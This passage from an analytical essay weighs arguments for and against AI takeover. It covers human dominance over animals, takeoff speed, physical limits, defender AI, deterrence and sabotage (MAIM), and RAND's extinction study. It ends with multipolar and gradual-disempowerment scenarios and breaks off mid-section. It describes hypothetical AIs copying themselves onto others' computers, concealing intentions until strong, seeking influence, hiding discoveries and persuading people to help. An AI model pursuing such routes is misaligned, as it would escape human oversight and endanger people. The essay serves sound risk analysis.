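In the forum discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, one participant quotes the writer David Chapman as saying that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. That is probably an exaggeration, since early humans had fire and spears. But gorillas shared a continent with *Homo sapiens* for nearly all of this time and never came close to extinction. Guns, logging and farms put them in danger, and people acquired guns and chainsaws without evolving new brains. The Industrial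 Revolution began only about ten generations ago, far too recently for genetic change to explain it.

Human brains had reached roughly their modern size by 300,000 years ago, but they kept changing shape until perhaps 35,000 years ago, so improved thinking may have helped people spread out of Africa. Researchers disagree about how much hunting and how much a changing climate contributed to the extinctions in Australia and the Americas. New Zealand is a clearer case. Polynesian settlers arrived around 1300 and within about two centuries had wiped out the moa, flightless birds that could weigh over 200 kilograms. The settlers had no metal or writing, so people could destroy some other species without industry, though they needed boats, hunting methods and fire, all inherited from earlier generations.

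### The Neanderthals

Gorillas have very little culture that could compete with ours. Neanderthals resembled us much more closely, so they are a better guide to what happens when two intelligent, tool-using populations meet. They had brains at least as large as ours, controlled fire, made complex stone tools and hunted large animals. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe.

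Nobody knows why Neanderthals died out. Modern humans may have had better language, better weapons or larger networks of allies. Neanderthals lived in small, inbred groups, which a run of bad luck or a cold spell could have wiped out. Modern humans may also have brought diseases. Some Neanderthals had children with modern humans, and people whose ancestors lived outside Africa still get about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals. In 2017 the biologists Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman showed with a computer model that Neanderthals could have vanished even if neither population had an advantage, simply because modern humans kept migrating from Africa.

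The case's implications for AI depend on which explanation is right. If a slight mental advantage was decisive, then having culture doesn't protect a population from a somewhat more intelligent rival, which is worrying for humans. If the difference in population size was decisive, greater intelligence wasn't the cause, but that isn't very reassuring either, because AIs could become extremely numerous. Under every explanation, the replacement took thousands of years, and there is no sign that anyone planned it.

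### Where the comparison breaks down

Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that the gap between chimpanzees and modern humans arose from two changes that can only happen once. Humans gained symbolic language, and they gained cumulative technology. An AI could use language better and improve technology faster, but it could not repeat the step of first acquiring them. Vinding also argues that people can understand much more about a superior mind than chimpanzees can about us, because physics limits what such a mind can do, and economics and game theory partly describe how it would have to compete.

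He is right that these steps were unusual, and this undermines the assumption that a further increase in intelligence must bring a similar increase in power. But understanding an opponent in general terms gives little protection. For example, a person can spend an afternoon learning how a chess program works and still lose to it every time.

Vinding uses chess to argue that the human range of ability is wide. A beginner has a rating of about 300, the highest rating a human has reached is 2882, and Vinding puts perfect play at around 3600. The champion is therefore much closer to perfection than to a beginner. But we can't infer from this how the champion would do against a stronger player. A gap of 700 rating points would leave the champion with less than 2% of the available points in a match, and the best program's rating in 2024 was slightly above his estimate for perfect play.

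Another difference is that chimpanzees did not design humans. People choose how to train an AI, can test it before deciding whether to release it, and own the computers it runs on. This advantage is limited, because developers don't write a neural network's abilities by hand and understand only part of how it works. Still, it is one of humanity's main defences, and the comparison with other animals leaves it out.

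Human dominance is also a single case. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* looked for a general pattern of cleverer animals controlling less clever ones and couldn't find it. Chimpanzees are probably cleverer than leopards, but leopards sometimes eat them. Humans don't control every simpler species either. Malaria, which mosquitoes spread, still kills about 600,000 people a year, despite a century of effort to stop it. Gorillas are easy to dominate because they are few, conspicuous and slow to breed. Humans are slow to breed too, but there are eight billion of us, spread across every continent.

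Within human societies, the cleverest people are rarely in charge. Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer compared the heads of Swedish companies with other men, using tests that the men had taken for military service. The typical head of a large company was in about the top 17% for cognitive ability, so hundreds of thousands of Swedes scored higher. Power also depends on trust, connections, luck and wanting the job. A defender of the AI risk argument can fairly reply that people differ far less from each other in intelligence than they do from chimpanzees. We can't infer from the Swedish data what a difference that large would do, but the data do show that small advantages in intelligence don't reliably bring power.

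Finally, species have other relationships besides domination. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* discusses mutualism, in which each species provides something that the other needs. This is a reason to hope for a better outcome than the gorillas', but it doesn't count against the takeover premise. Dogs and people benefit each other, but people still decide where dogs live and whether they breed.

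### If culture is what matters

Defenders can accept Henrich's account and argue that if humans are powerful because they accumulate knowledge, an AI that accumulated it better might be more powerful still. A person needs twenty or thirty years to become an expert, and most of that expertise dies with them, whereas a company can copy an expert AI in minutes.

A simple calculation shows why accurate copying matters so much. If each learner has a probability p of copying a skill correctly, the expected number of attempts until someone gets it wrong is

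1 / (1 − p)

The chain lasts 10 attempts on average when p is 90%, 20 when p is 95%, and 1,000 when p is 99.9%. Ngo mentions the doubling from 90% to 95% in a post that discusses *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* that would make them better at accumulating culture. Ngo also cites experiments by Lewis and Laland which suggest that culture becomes rapidly more useful as copying improves. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so a population of AIs would be in no danger of losing knowledge such as how to make a kayak.

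This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Henrich's account makes AI harmless. But defenders then expect AI to win whether human power came from brains or from culture, because they think AI will have better versions of both. Human history therefore can't test their view, and support for it has to come from evidence about AI itself.

The reply also overlooks that people can use much of what AIs discover, whereas chimpanzees can't read our manuals. If AIs and people draw on the same stock of knowledge, AI progress makes people more powerful too, and the AIs' advantage depends on how much they keep secret or how much they produce that people can't absorb in time. For example, an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might be far too long for anyone to read, but mathematicians could still use the result if they could check the proof by computer.

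A different reply is that culture itself requires intelligence. Ngo considers three explanations for why other apes have so little culture. He gives 40% to the idea that culture isn't very useful until a species is already good at other things, such as remembering and copying accurately. He gives 45% to the idea that apes could have evolved it fairly easily but didn't, because language and teaching help an individual only if others take part. He gives the remaining 15% to the idea that cultural skills are too complicated to evolve without strong general intelligence. If the first or third explanation is right, intelligence helped cause human dominance, because it got humans past the threshold beyond which culture could build up. It is unknown whether AIs would pass another threshold that brings a comparable increase in power, and the human case gives no reason to expect one.

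### Yudkowsky and Christiano on human evolution

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated whether human evolution is a reason to expect AI to become powerful suddenly. Yudkowsky thinks it is. He roughly estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than 10% of our effect on the world. Evolution selected our ancestors for making hand axes and outwitting one another, and the same brains could also build nuclear power stations. So at least one small change in design has produced an enormous change in ability, and AI developers might stumble on another.

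He compares this to two almost identical nuclear reactors, only one of which explodes. In the first, every 1,000 neutrons produce 999 in the next generation, and the reaction dies out. In the second, they produce 1,001, and the reaction grows about 22,000-fold in 10,000 generations.

Christiano answers in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* that evolution selected chimpanzees for having more offspring in the forest, not for being useful. A talent for accumulating technology brought an individual little benefit there. Once that talent began to help individuals have more offspring, it improved quickly because there had been little selection for it before. AI developers want their systems to be useful from the start, so they will look for such improvements all along and find them earlier, in weaker systems. AI's usefulness should therefore rise more smoothly.

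Ngo is unsure about both halves of this answer. He gives a 50% probability to the claim that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for culture throughout, and only 30% to the claim that AI developers will continually pursue whatever makes AI more capable. Researchers do neglect good ideas, as when many dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early kind in 1969. Ngo also suspects that nobody would have predicted large benefits from culture in chimpanzees before seeing an example of it. Even so, he moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast rise.

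Pope rejects the inference altogether in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He argues that human abilities grew rapidly because culture let people keep what each generation had learned, which genes couldn't pass on. AI developers have never faced that obstacle, because they can train each new model on what people and earlier models have produced. If he is right, AI can't make a similar leap by starting to retain learning that was previously lost.

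Events since 2021 have favoured Christiano on the part of the dispute that people can check. He predicted that coding assistants would start out nearly useless, improve step by step, and greatly speed up programming before AI transformed everything else. That is roughly what happened, and the length of software task that AI can finish has grown along a fairly regular curve. But Yudkowsky had said that he was more confident about what would happen once AI was well past the human level. He also said that people would always be able to find some earlier system that seemed to foreshadow the decisive one. Gradual progress so far therefore doesn't refute him, but it doesn't support his prediction of a sudden jump either.

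### Which kinds of takeover the case supports

The history of humans and other animals best supports the weakest version of the takeover premise, which is that humanity could lose control by some route. Humans had a better way of accumulating knowledge than other animals, and came to determine what happened to them, usually without intending to.

Human dominance over other animals gives some support to the idea that many AIs could conquer humanity. Humans dominated as a large population with shared knowledge, which millions of AI copies would resemble more than a lone genius would. The analogy is weaker when it comes to resistance, because no other animal organised a defence against humans, studied their weapons or controlled their food supply, whereas people would be able to do the equivalent of all three to AIs.

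Human dominance over other animals hardly supports the claim that a single AI could conquer humanity. No single human has ever dominated the gorillas, and a person alone in the forest without tools would lose a fight with one. A defender can answer that one AI might do as much thinking as a whole civilisation. That may be true, but the reason to believe it is the speed and scale of computers, not the human record with other animals.

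The same applies to a sudden takeover. Humans took about 12,000 years to get from the first farms to the present, which is very fast by evolutionary standards but still spanned hundreds of generations. At 10,000 times the speed, the same history would take about 14 months. Anyone who expects AI to move that fast has to explain how it would speed up harvests, factories and experiments as well as thought.

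## Objections to decisive advantage from physical limits, defenders and deterrence

The Manhattan Project employed many of the world's best physicists, but it spent most of its money on industrial production, which their expertise couldn't replace. Of the nearly $2 billion it had spent by the end of 1945, more than 80% went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made enriched uranium and plutonium, and about 4% went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. A superintelligence in charge of Los Alamos might have finished the design in a day, but it would still have had to wait for Hanford to produce the plutonium.

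### Materials, experiments and time

The example supports an objection to the idea that a much cleverer AI would quickly become a much more powerful one:

1. To defeat everyone else, an AI would need new weapons or other new technology.
2. Producing these takes materials, energy, experiments and factories.
3. Extra intelligence can speed up this work only so far.
4. So an AI would gain power much more slowly than it gained intelligence, and others would have time to respond.

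Govind Pimpale adds in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that armies have to fit a new weapon into their existing forces, and that the weapon may not work the first time they use it.

A better designer would need fewer experiments and could choose weapons that existing factories can make. An AI might not need new weapons at all, because it could deceive or persuade the people who control existing ones. Some routes to power also need hardly any materials. Pimpale notes that a nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium and a biological weapon requires a laboratory, but a cyberweapon requires only a computer.

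Pimpale expects the first decisive technology to be one that people can already foresee. Early superintelligence would probably develop such technologies before unforeseen ones, and anyone who could win with one would have a reason to act before rivals caught up. H. G. Wells, for example, described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built one, though we can't tell from one successful prediction how many other weapons took everyone by surprise. If Pimpale is right, defenders can prepare for a fairly short list of threats, which weakens the argument that humanity would lose to a move nobody can foresee.

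The need for materials is a strong objection to the idea that one AI could conquer the world within days by inventing new hardware. It is a much weaker objection to conquest over decades, because there would be time to build factories. It doesn't apply to gradual disempowerment, since people would supply the materials.

### Power, forecasting and persuasion

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the world as electricity did, over decades and under the control of people and organisations. They think the important property is power, the ability to modify one's environment, and that people owe their power more to technology than to intelligence. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they stress the long causal chain between more capable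 AI and its effects on society.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that people developed technology by using their intelligence. Powerful people can also hire physicists who are cleverer than they are. The causal chain also describes AI that people choose to adopt, but an AI that copied itself onto other people's computers wouldn't have to wait to be adopted.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can greatly outperform people at some of the tasks that bring power. They attribute machines' large advantage at chess to speed, but think many other tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning that chance limits how well anyone can do. They think people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, and these predictions are easier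 to test than most claims in this debate.

The best evidence on forecasting comes from the website Metaculus, where a team of professional forecasters competes against a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the AI team's average score against the professionals, with zero meaning a tie.

| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
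| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is far too small to distinguish from luck, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result against superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate from those. Hatch objects in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the AI systems also answered completely different questions from the superforecasters. Hatch runs a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, but this is a fair objection to the institute's comparison. It doesn't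 apply to the Metaculus contest, which compares the two teams directly.

The forecasting prediction has therefore held so far, but AI closed almost the whole gap in about a year. Whether it can go much further depends on how predictable the world is. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander makes three rough estimates of the limit, based on how far prediction markets improved on simple statistics, how far an outstanding team of forecasters improved on ordinary professionals, and how far chess programs have surpassed people. If a market of skilled forecasters gave a 50% chance to an event that then happened, the best possible AI would on average have given it 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on the estimate.

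These figures make the advantage look smaller than it is. Suppose an AI says 64% on half of such questions and 36% on the other half, and both numbers are accurate. Of the events that happen, it will have given 64% to 64 in every 100 and 36% to the rest, so its average is

0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36 ≈ 0.54

An average of 54% can therefore mean picking the right side of a toss-up 64% of the time, and an average of 62% can mean picking it about 75% of the time. That would be a valuable advantage over thousands of decisions, though any single plan could easily fail. A strategist also needs to know what will happen if she does one thing rather than another. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such conditional questions among the things researchers still have to test.

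The evidence against the prediction about persuasion is stronger. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people paid to talk quiz-takers into right or wrong answers. The model did better at both, and the quiz-takers it misled earned less money. But the stakes were small, and the human persuaders weren't professionals. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 British adults. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, but tended to make its claims less accurate. The study measured changes in people's opinions about policy, which are still much easier to bring about than getting an officer to hand over a missile base.

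*AI is Not Normal Technology* calls both predictions false or soon to be false. That goes too far for forecasting, where AI has only matched humans. Even if both predictions hold, they are mainly evidence against a single AI outwitting everyone else in the near future. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that progress will stop at the stage they describe, and they write "We do not know" about what comes afterwards.

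### Defenders with AI of their own

Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than "people acting with the help of AI". This is nearly true by definition, because any improvement in AI also improves what people can do with its help. After losing to a chess computer in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted contests in which people played alongside programs. For years these teams beat programs playing alone, but by about 2013 the human partner had become useless.

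The point about teams is more useful as a claim about defence. People don't need to contribute to the chess moves if a program plays for their side. A rogue AI would have to defeat people and all the AI systems working for them, not humanity as it was in 2014.

Suppose a rogue AI controls 5% of the world's AI chips, and defenders with equally good systems control the rest. The defenders can then put in 19 times as much effort. If the rogue AI's software is ten times as productive as theirs, their advantage falls to about two to one. So the argument that defenders would stop a rogue AI is strong when many developers are at a similar level and much weaker when one is far ahead.

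Attackers may also be able to make up for smaller numbers, since they need to find only one weakness while defenders have to fix them all. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz mentions "patch lag", the delay before organisations install the latest defences. Much critical infrastructure runs on old software, so it may remain unprotected even when a good defence exists.

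A mathematical discovery could matter even more than an outdated program. Suppose an AI found a weakness in the cryptography that protects the internet. People who expect humanity to lose have this kind of discovery in mind, because exploiting it would take no new factory or weapon. The defenders could switch to a safer method before anyone attacked if their own AI found the weakness first, but a rogue AI that found it first would have strong reason to keep it secret.

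Defenders with comparable AI are a serious obstacle to conquest by one AI, but not to conquest by many AIs if the defenders' own systems join the attack. Relying on AI for defence could also make gradual disempowerment more likely.

### Nuclear retaliation

A state that led in AI would still face rivals able to destroy its cities. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that to gain a decisive advantage, it would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept. This is technically demanding. If a rival has n warheads and an attacker has a probability p of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is

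P = pⁿ

An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 warheads has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 90%, the attacker needs a success rate of about 99.9% per warhead.

The formula assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, but an attack on the system that transmits launch orders might disable every warhead at once. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes other possibilities, such as sensors that reveal every submarine and a missile defence that stops whatever the enemy launches. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports a reply from the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Nobody can settle this yet,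 but a government that was 90% sure of success would still be accepting a one-in-ten chance of losing its cities.

Nuclear weapons would do less to prevent what Hendrycks and colleagues call "subnuclear dominance", in which a state subdues its rivals by means such as cyberweapons or drones, without disabling their nuclear forces. They contrast this with a "strategic monopoly", which would leave rivals entirely at one state's mercy.

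### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that states can also deter one another from trying to build superintelligence:

1. A state that built and controlled a superintelligence could threaten the survival of its rivals.
2. A state that built one and lost control of it would endanger everyone.
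3. So rivals have a reason to stop the project in either case.
4. They can do this fairly easily, by secretly corrupting the AI's training, hacking the developer or bombing its data centres.
5. So no state will dare to make an open bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a rival's project before it succeeds, rather than to punish an attack afterwards as in nuclear deterrence. They think MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers. To make it more stable, they want states to agree on which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside those centres.

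Their historical examples are less reassuring than they might seem. They mention that Bertrand Russell proposed striking the Soviet Union first and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Nobody carried out either attack, and the Soviet Union and China both got the bomb.

Mowshowitz doubts that MAIM is the default, because each state would have to believe that its rivals will recognise the approach of superintelligence, that they will attack to prevent it, and that the attack will either work or lead to total war. North Korea built nuclear weapons after betting correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop it, and a nuclear test is much easier to recognise than the last step before superintelligence. Even successful sabotage might delay a project by only a few months, because developers keep backups, and human saboteurs will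 become less effective as AI takes over more of the work and the checking.

Patell and Guest worry about the opposite failure, in which a state attacks because it wrongly believes its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. They suggest that the United States could reassure its adversaries by committing not to threaten their survival. They admit such a promise would be hard to believe, since the gains from breaking it could outweigh almost any penalty.

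### Whether deterrence binds a rogue AI

Most of these objections are about one state dominating others. Rendall and colleagues point out that if a superintelligence escapes human control, it might "itself become the hierarch", the power at the top. It would face different obstacles from those a state would face.

| Obstacle | For a state that wants to dominate other states | For a rogue AI that wants to dominate humanity |
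|---|---|---|
| Nuclear retaliation | Rivals can destroy its cities. | It has no cities, though a nuclear war could destroy the computers and power stations it needs. |
| Sabotage of the project | Rivals may stop it before it succeeds. | This can prevent the AI from existing, but only if someone acts in time. |
| Theft of its AI | Rivals gain the same abilities. | Rivals gain another copy of the rogue AI. |
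| Disobedience | Soldiers and officials may refuse orders. | Copies of the AI may all cooperate, but any human helpers may refuse. |

MAIM offers some protection against a rogue AI because it could deter governments from building one, but it does little once such an AI has escaped. The AI might have copies in several countries, so a government that wanted to destroy it might have to bomb its own data centres and its allies'. Threatening cities would endanger people, but not necessarily anything the AI values.

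An AI that relied on people for electricity and new chips would have a reason to avoid a nuclear war, but this would not restrain it from taking control of civilisation. Nuclear deterrence is therefore a strong objection to the claim that one state could become dominant, but a weak objection to every version of the takeover premise.

### Microsoft and the continuum

Sabotage and bans both require people to act while they can still stop the AI. Yudkowsky and Soares think this opportunity ends at a definite point, before which an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction. They think any safety measure after that point has to work the first time, because a superintelligence that tried to kill everyone would succeed.

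Barnett and colleagues reply that power lies on a continuum, from agents that can do nothing to agents that could easily conquer everyone. They place Microsoft somewhere in the middle, because it couldn't easily conquer the world but would be hard for anyone to shut down. They expect AIs to pass through a similar stage, in which people can observe and correct problems. They compare this to using genetic engineering to make humans smarter over many generations. The enhanced humans would eventually be able to defeat everyone else, but society would have had many chances to make changes first.

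The comparison shows that power can come in degrees. But people can control Microsoft partly because its employees can resign, leak documents or go to prison. An AI with the same resources might have none of these weaknesses. Microsoft is hard to shut down mainly because so many hospitals, banks and governments use its software. If AI systems became equally hard to remove for the same reason, that would be a step towards gradual disempowerment.

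Even if AI capabilities increase along a continuum, people may still have little time to respond while those capabilities are intermediate. Generations of enhanced humans would take centuries to grow up, whereas developers release new AI models every few months. An AI that knew it was too weak to overpower humanity might also behave well until it was strong enough, so problems might stay hidden while people could still correct them. Barnett and colleagues are right that Yudkowsky and Soares need an argument for either a sudden jump in capabilities or such concealment.

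The continuum argument doesn't refute any version of the takeover premise. Barnett and colleagues accept that enhanced humans could eventually defeat everyone else, which implies that a sufficiently capable group could overpower humanity. They dispute that humanity would get only one chance to prevent it.

### RAND's attempt to describe human extinction

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied whether AI could kill every human. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team considered only whether AI could succeed, not whether it would try. They hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this by examining three kinds of attack.

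Vermeer's team concluded that firing all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

An engineered disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the population. A combination of diseases could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to find the communities that had isolated themselves. The team couldn't rule this scenario out.

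**Heating the planet.** Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes, less than the weight of plastic produced each year, would make the Earth uninhabitable. The AI would have to organise this production without anyone stopping it.

Vermeer's article describes extinction as very hard to cause but possible. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report calls the heating scenario a true extinction threat and a "potential falsification" of the team's hypothesis, although it was unclear how AI would help cause it. It also notes that an attacker could combine methods, such as by using nuclear weapons against the survivors of a disease.

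The team found that an AI would need four things in every scenario:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers

The last requirement is a good reason to doubt that the AI systems of 2025 could have killed everyone. If most people died, the power stations would soon stop, and so would the data centres. Capable robots would remove this obstacle.

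The study's main limitation is that it examined three known dangers, and a superintelligence might find another. Still, it put numbers on scenarios that most people leave vague, and found that killing everyone is much harder than killing almost everyone.

Its findings count against rapid extinction, and so against the most literal reading of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They have little bearing on conquest, which can succeed with far fewer deaths. Japan surrendered in 1945 after losing roughly 4% of its population, with millions of soldiers still under arms. An AI that wanted power could also keep its human maintainers alive and force them to work, so it wouldn't need to survive without them, which is the requirement that makes extinction hardest.

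## From one dominant AI to many AIs and gradual loss of control

Armies, nuclear weapons and defensive AI systems are obstacles to an AI that has to fight for power, but they don't help if people give it power. Writers on AI risk have described many catastrophes in which no single AI defeats everyone else, and these accounts have become more prominent as AI progress has spread across several companies and countries. A sceptic may suspect that proponents of the risk argument failed to show that one AI could conquer the world, and so moved to a claim that was easier to defend.

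### Bostrom's world without a ruler

In *The future of human evolution*, Bostrom (2004) explored futures in which unchecked evolution keeps producing complex, intelligent forms of organisation but gradually eliminates every kind of being that people care about. For example, minds that devote nothing to play or art might outcompete minds that do. The danger in these futures comes from having no one in charge, and he argued that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to control evolution, which would require something close to a singleton.

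*Superintelligence* has a chapter on "multipolar" scenarios, in which no single agent takes over. According to *Superintelligence 17*, from KatjaGrace's reading group, Bostrom imagines cheap machine substitutes for workers arriving quickly in a world with little regulation and strong property rights. Wages would fall to about the price of the substitutes, which might be too little for a person to live on. Bostrom compares workers with horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million in the early 1950s. Unlike horses, people would start out owning all the machines, and the main point still in dispute is whether they would keep them.

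### Christiano's two failures

In *What failure looks like* (March 2019), Christiano says that failure will probably not look like the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage. He describes two other ways it could happen.

In the slow one, which he calls "going out with a whimper", AI makes people much better at pursuing whatever they can measure. Police forces use it to reduce reported crime, and hiding failures and discouraging complaints works better than preventing crime. Similar gaps open between a company's profits and its value to customers, and between what voters believe about a law and what the law does. People correct these problems for a while, until the system is too complicated for human reasoning to fix. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, partly because people really are getting richer.

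In the sudden scenario, called "going out with a bang", some AI systems come to seek influence because doing so helps them score well in training. They make themselves useful as long as that helps them gain influence. Then a war or a serious cyberattack causes a few of them to fail, the disruption causes others to fail, and people depend on them too heavily to recover. This can happen without the systems having a leader or a shared plan.

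The number of AIs alone could make such a situation hard to reverse. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI "employees", about twelve for every person alive. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AIs could stop anyone who tried to undo the change. Unlike Karnofsky's 317 million copies, which had to find computers to run on and hide from their owners, these AIs would already have the jobs. None of them would have to be cleverer than a person, but like Karnofsky's copies, they would have to act together.

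### Critch's production web

The mathematician Andrew Critch went further in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), describing how humanity could go extinct without any one agent causing it. In his main story, companies buy software that manages staff better than managers do. Firms that don't use it fall behind. The automated firms begin to trade mostly with one another, in mining, construction, power and manufacturing, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. The firms sell people excellent goods at very low prices, so nobody can show a court that they do harm. By the time people realise that the firms' aims differ from theirs, they depend on the firms too much to shut them down. The firms eventually use up the farmland, drinking water or oxygen that people need and machines don't.

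Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that adapt instead of falling behind. The story ends the same way each time because competition pushes everyone towards more automation, no matter who takes the next step. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process and compares it to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. Making one company's AI safe would therefore not be enough.

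The argument is weakest at the step from competition to extinction. A firm whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could be just as automated and efficient, and it would have reason to preserve the oxygen they need. Critch partly avoids this problem by supposing that the firms' real objectives come from training and are opaque, but then the story depends on misaligned AI as well as on competition. He could also point to pollution, which companies cause even though their owners breathe the same air, because each owner bears only a small part of the harm. But governments have reduced many kinds of pollution, usually long before it threatened everyone's life.

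### Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, in which an abrupt event destroys humanity or its prospects, from accumulative risks, in which smaller harms weaken society until a shock makes it collapse. Her main scenario, as Jedlička (2026) summarises it in *Why do we need social singularity?*, combines manipulation by AI assistants, attacks on computer systems, engineered diseases, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. In a reply to Cappelen and colleagues, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. No bank plans one, and the system looks sound until its reserves are so low that a single failure spreads.

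Vredenburgh argues that a technical plateau would not remove this risk, since moderately capable AI could do the damage if people used it everywhere. That makes Kasirzadeh's account easier to believe, but it also means she could be right about the danger even if both capability premises, which concern AI far more capable than people, were false. Evidence for her view therefore does not support those premises.

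### Gradual disempowerment

The most developed account comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Unlike Kasirzadeh, they don't need a final shock or a collapse. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly serve people, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly by choosing, as when they vote or shop, and partly because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
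3. AI that does the same work better and more cheaply would end the need for people and weaken their choices too.
4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. The economy, the state and culture influence one another, so losses in one cause losses in the others.
6. So people could permanently lose the ability to influence what happens to them, and perhaps even to feed themselves.

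Institutions treat people well partly because they need them. A king who starves his peasants has fewer taxpayers and soldiers, and a factory that mistreats its workers loses them to another factory. This need gives people some protection even where nobody votes. This protection is easy to overlook because no society has ever managed without human workers.

American workers receive about 60% of national income. If AI did almost all the work, wages would fall towards zero, and people who lived on wages could no longer influence what companies make through what they buy. Managers who kept people in charge would lose business to competitors who used AI to make decisions faster.

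**Culture.** Until now, people have created and spread every song, slogan and religion, so ideas that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could write most of what people read and act as their companions, and ideas could pass between AIs without going through a human mind. The belief that humans should give way to AI might then spread, even though a human community that adopted it would die out.

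Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and carry weapons. In February 1917, the Tsar fell after soldiers in Petrograd refused to keep shooting at crowds, a refusal that a government with an automated army would not face. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers would also have one less reason to care whether its citizens were healthy, educated or content.

Oil states are the nearest precedent. *Position* (2026), a proposal to tax the text that AI generates, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as countries that live on oil and leave most of their citizens in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say. These two countries fit the theory in a different way, by showing that people can be comfortable and still lack power. Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes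 countries less democratic. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries tend to be less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found in 2011 that growing oil wealth didn't reduce democracy. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

The interaction between the three systems is meant to explain why people wouldn't simply correct the problem. Suppose a company replaces its staff with AI and makes more money. It spends some of that money on lobbying for looser rules and on AI-written media that make automation popular. The government now depends on the company's taxes, and the former staff can't strike. Voters might normally use the state to protect their jobs, or public opinion to control the state, but here both remedies weaken as the problem grows.

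*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar loop inside a single institution. Officials treat human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more of it to AI. People then get out of practice and their judgment worsens, which makes further delegation look sensible. In the end they keep their votes and job titles but no longer decide anything. The paper does not measure how strong this mechanism is.

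### Two models of losing control

*Policy myopia*'s loop has a mathematical counterpart in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a model of one person and an AI adviser. At each step, the probabilities for what happens next are

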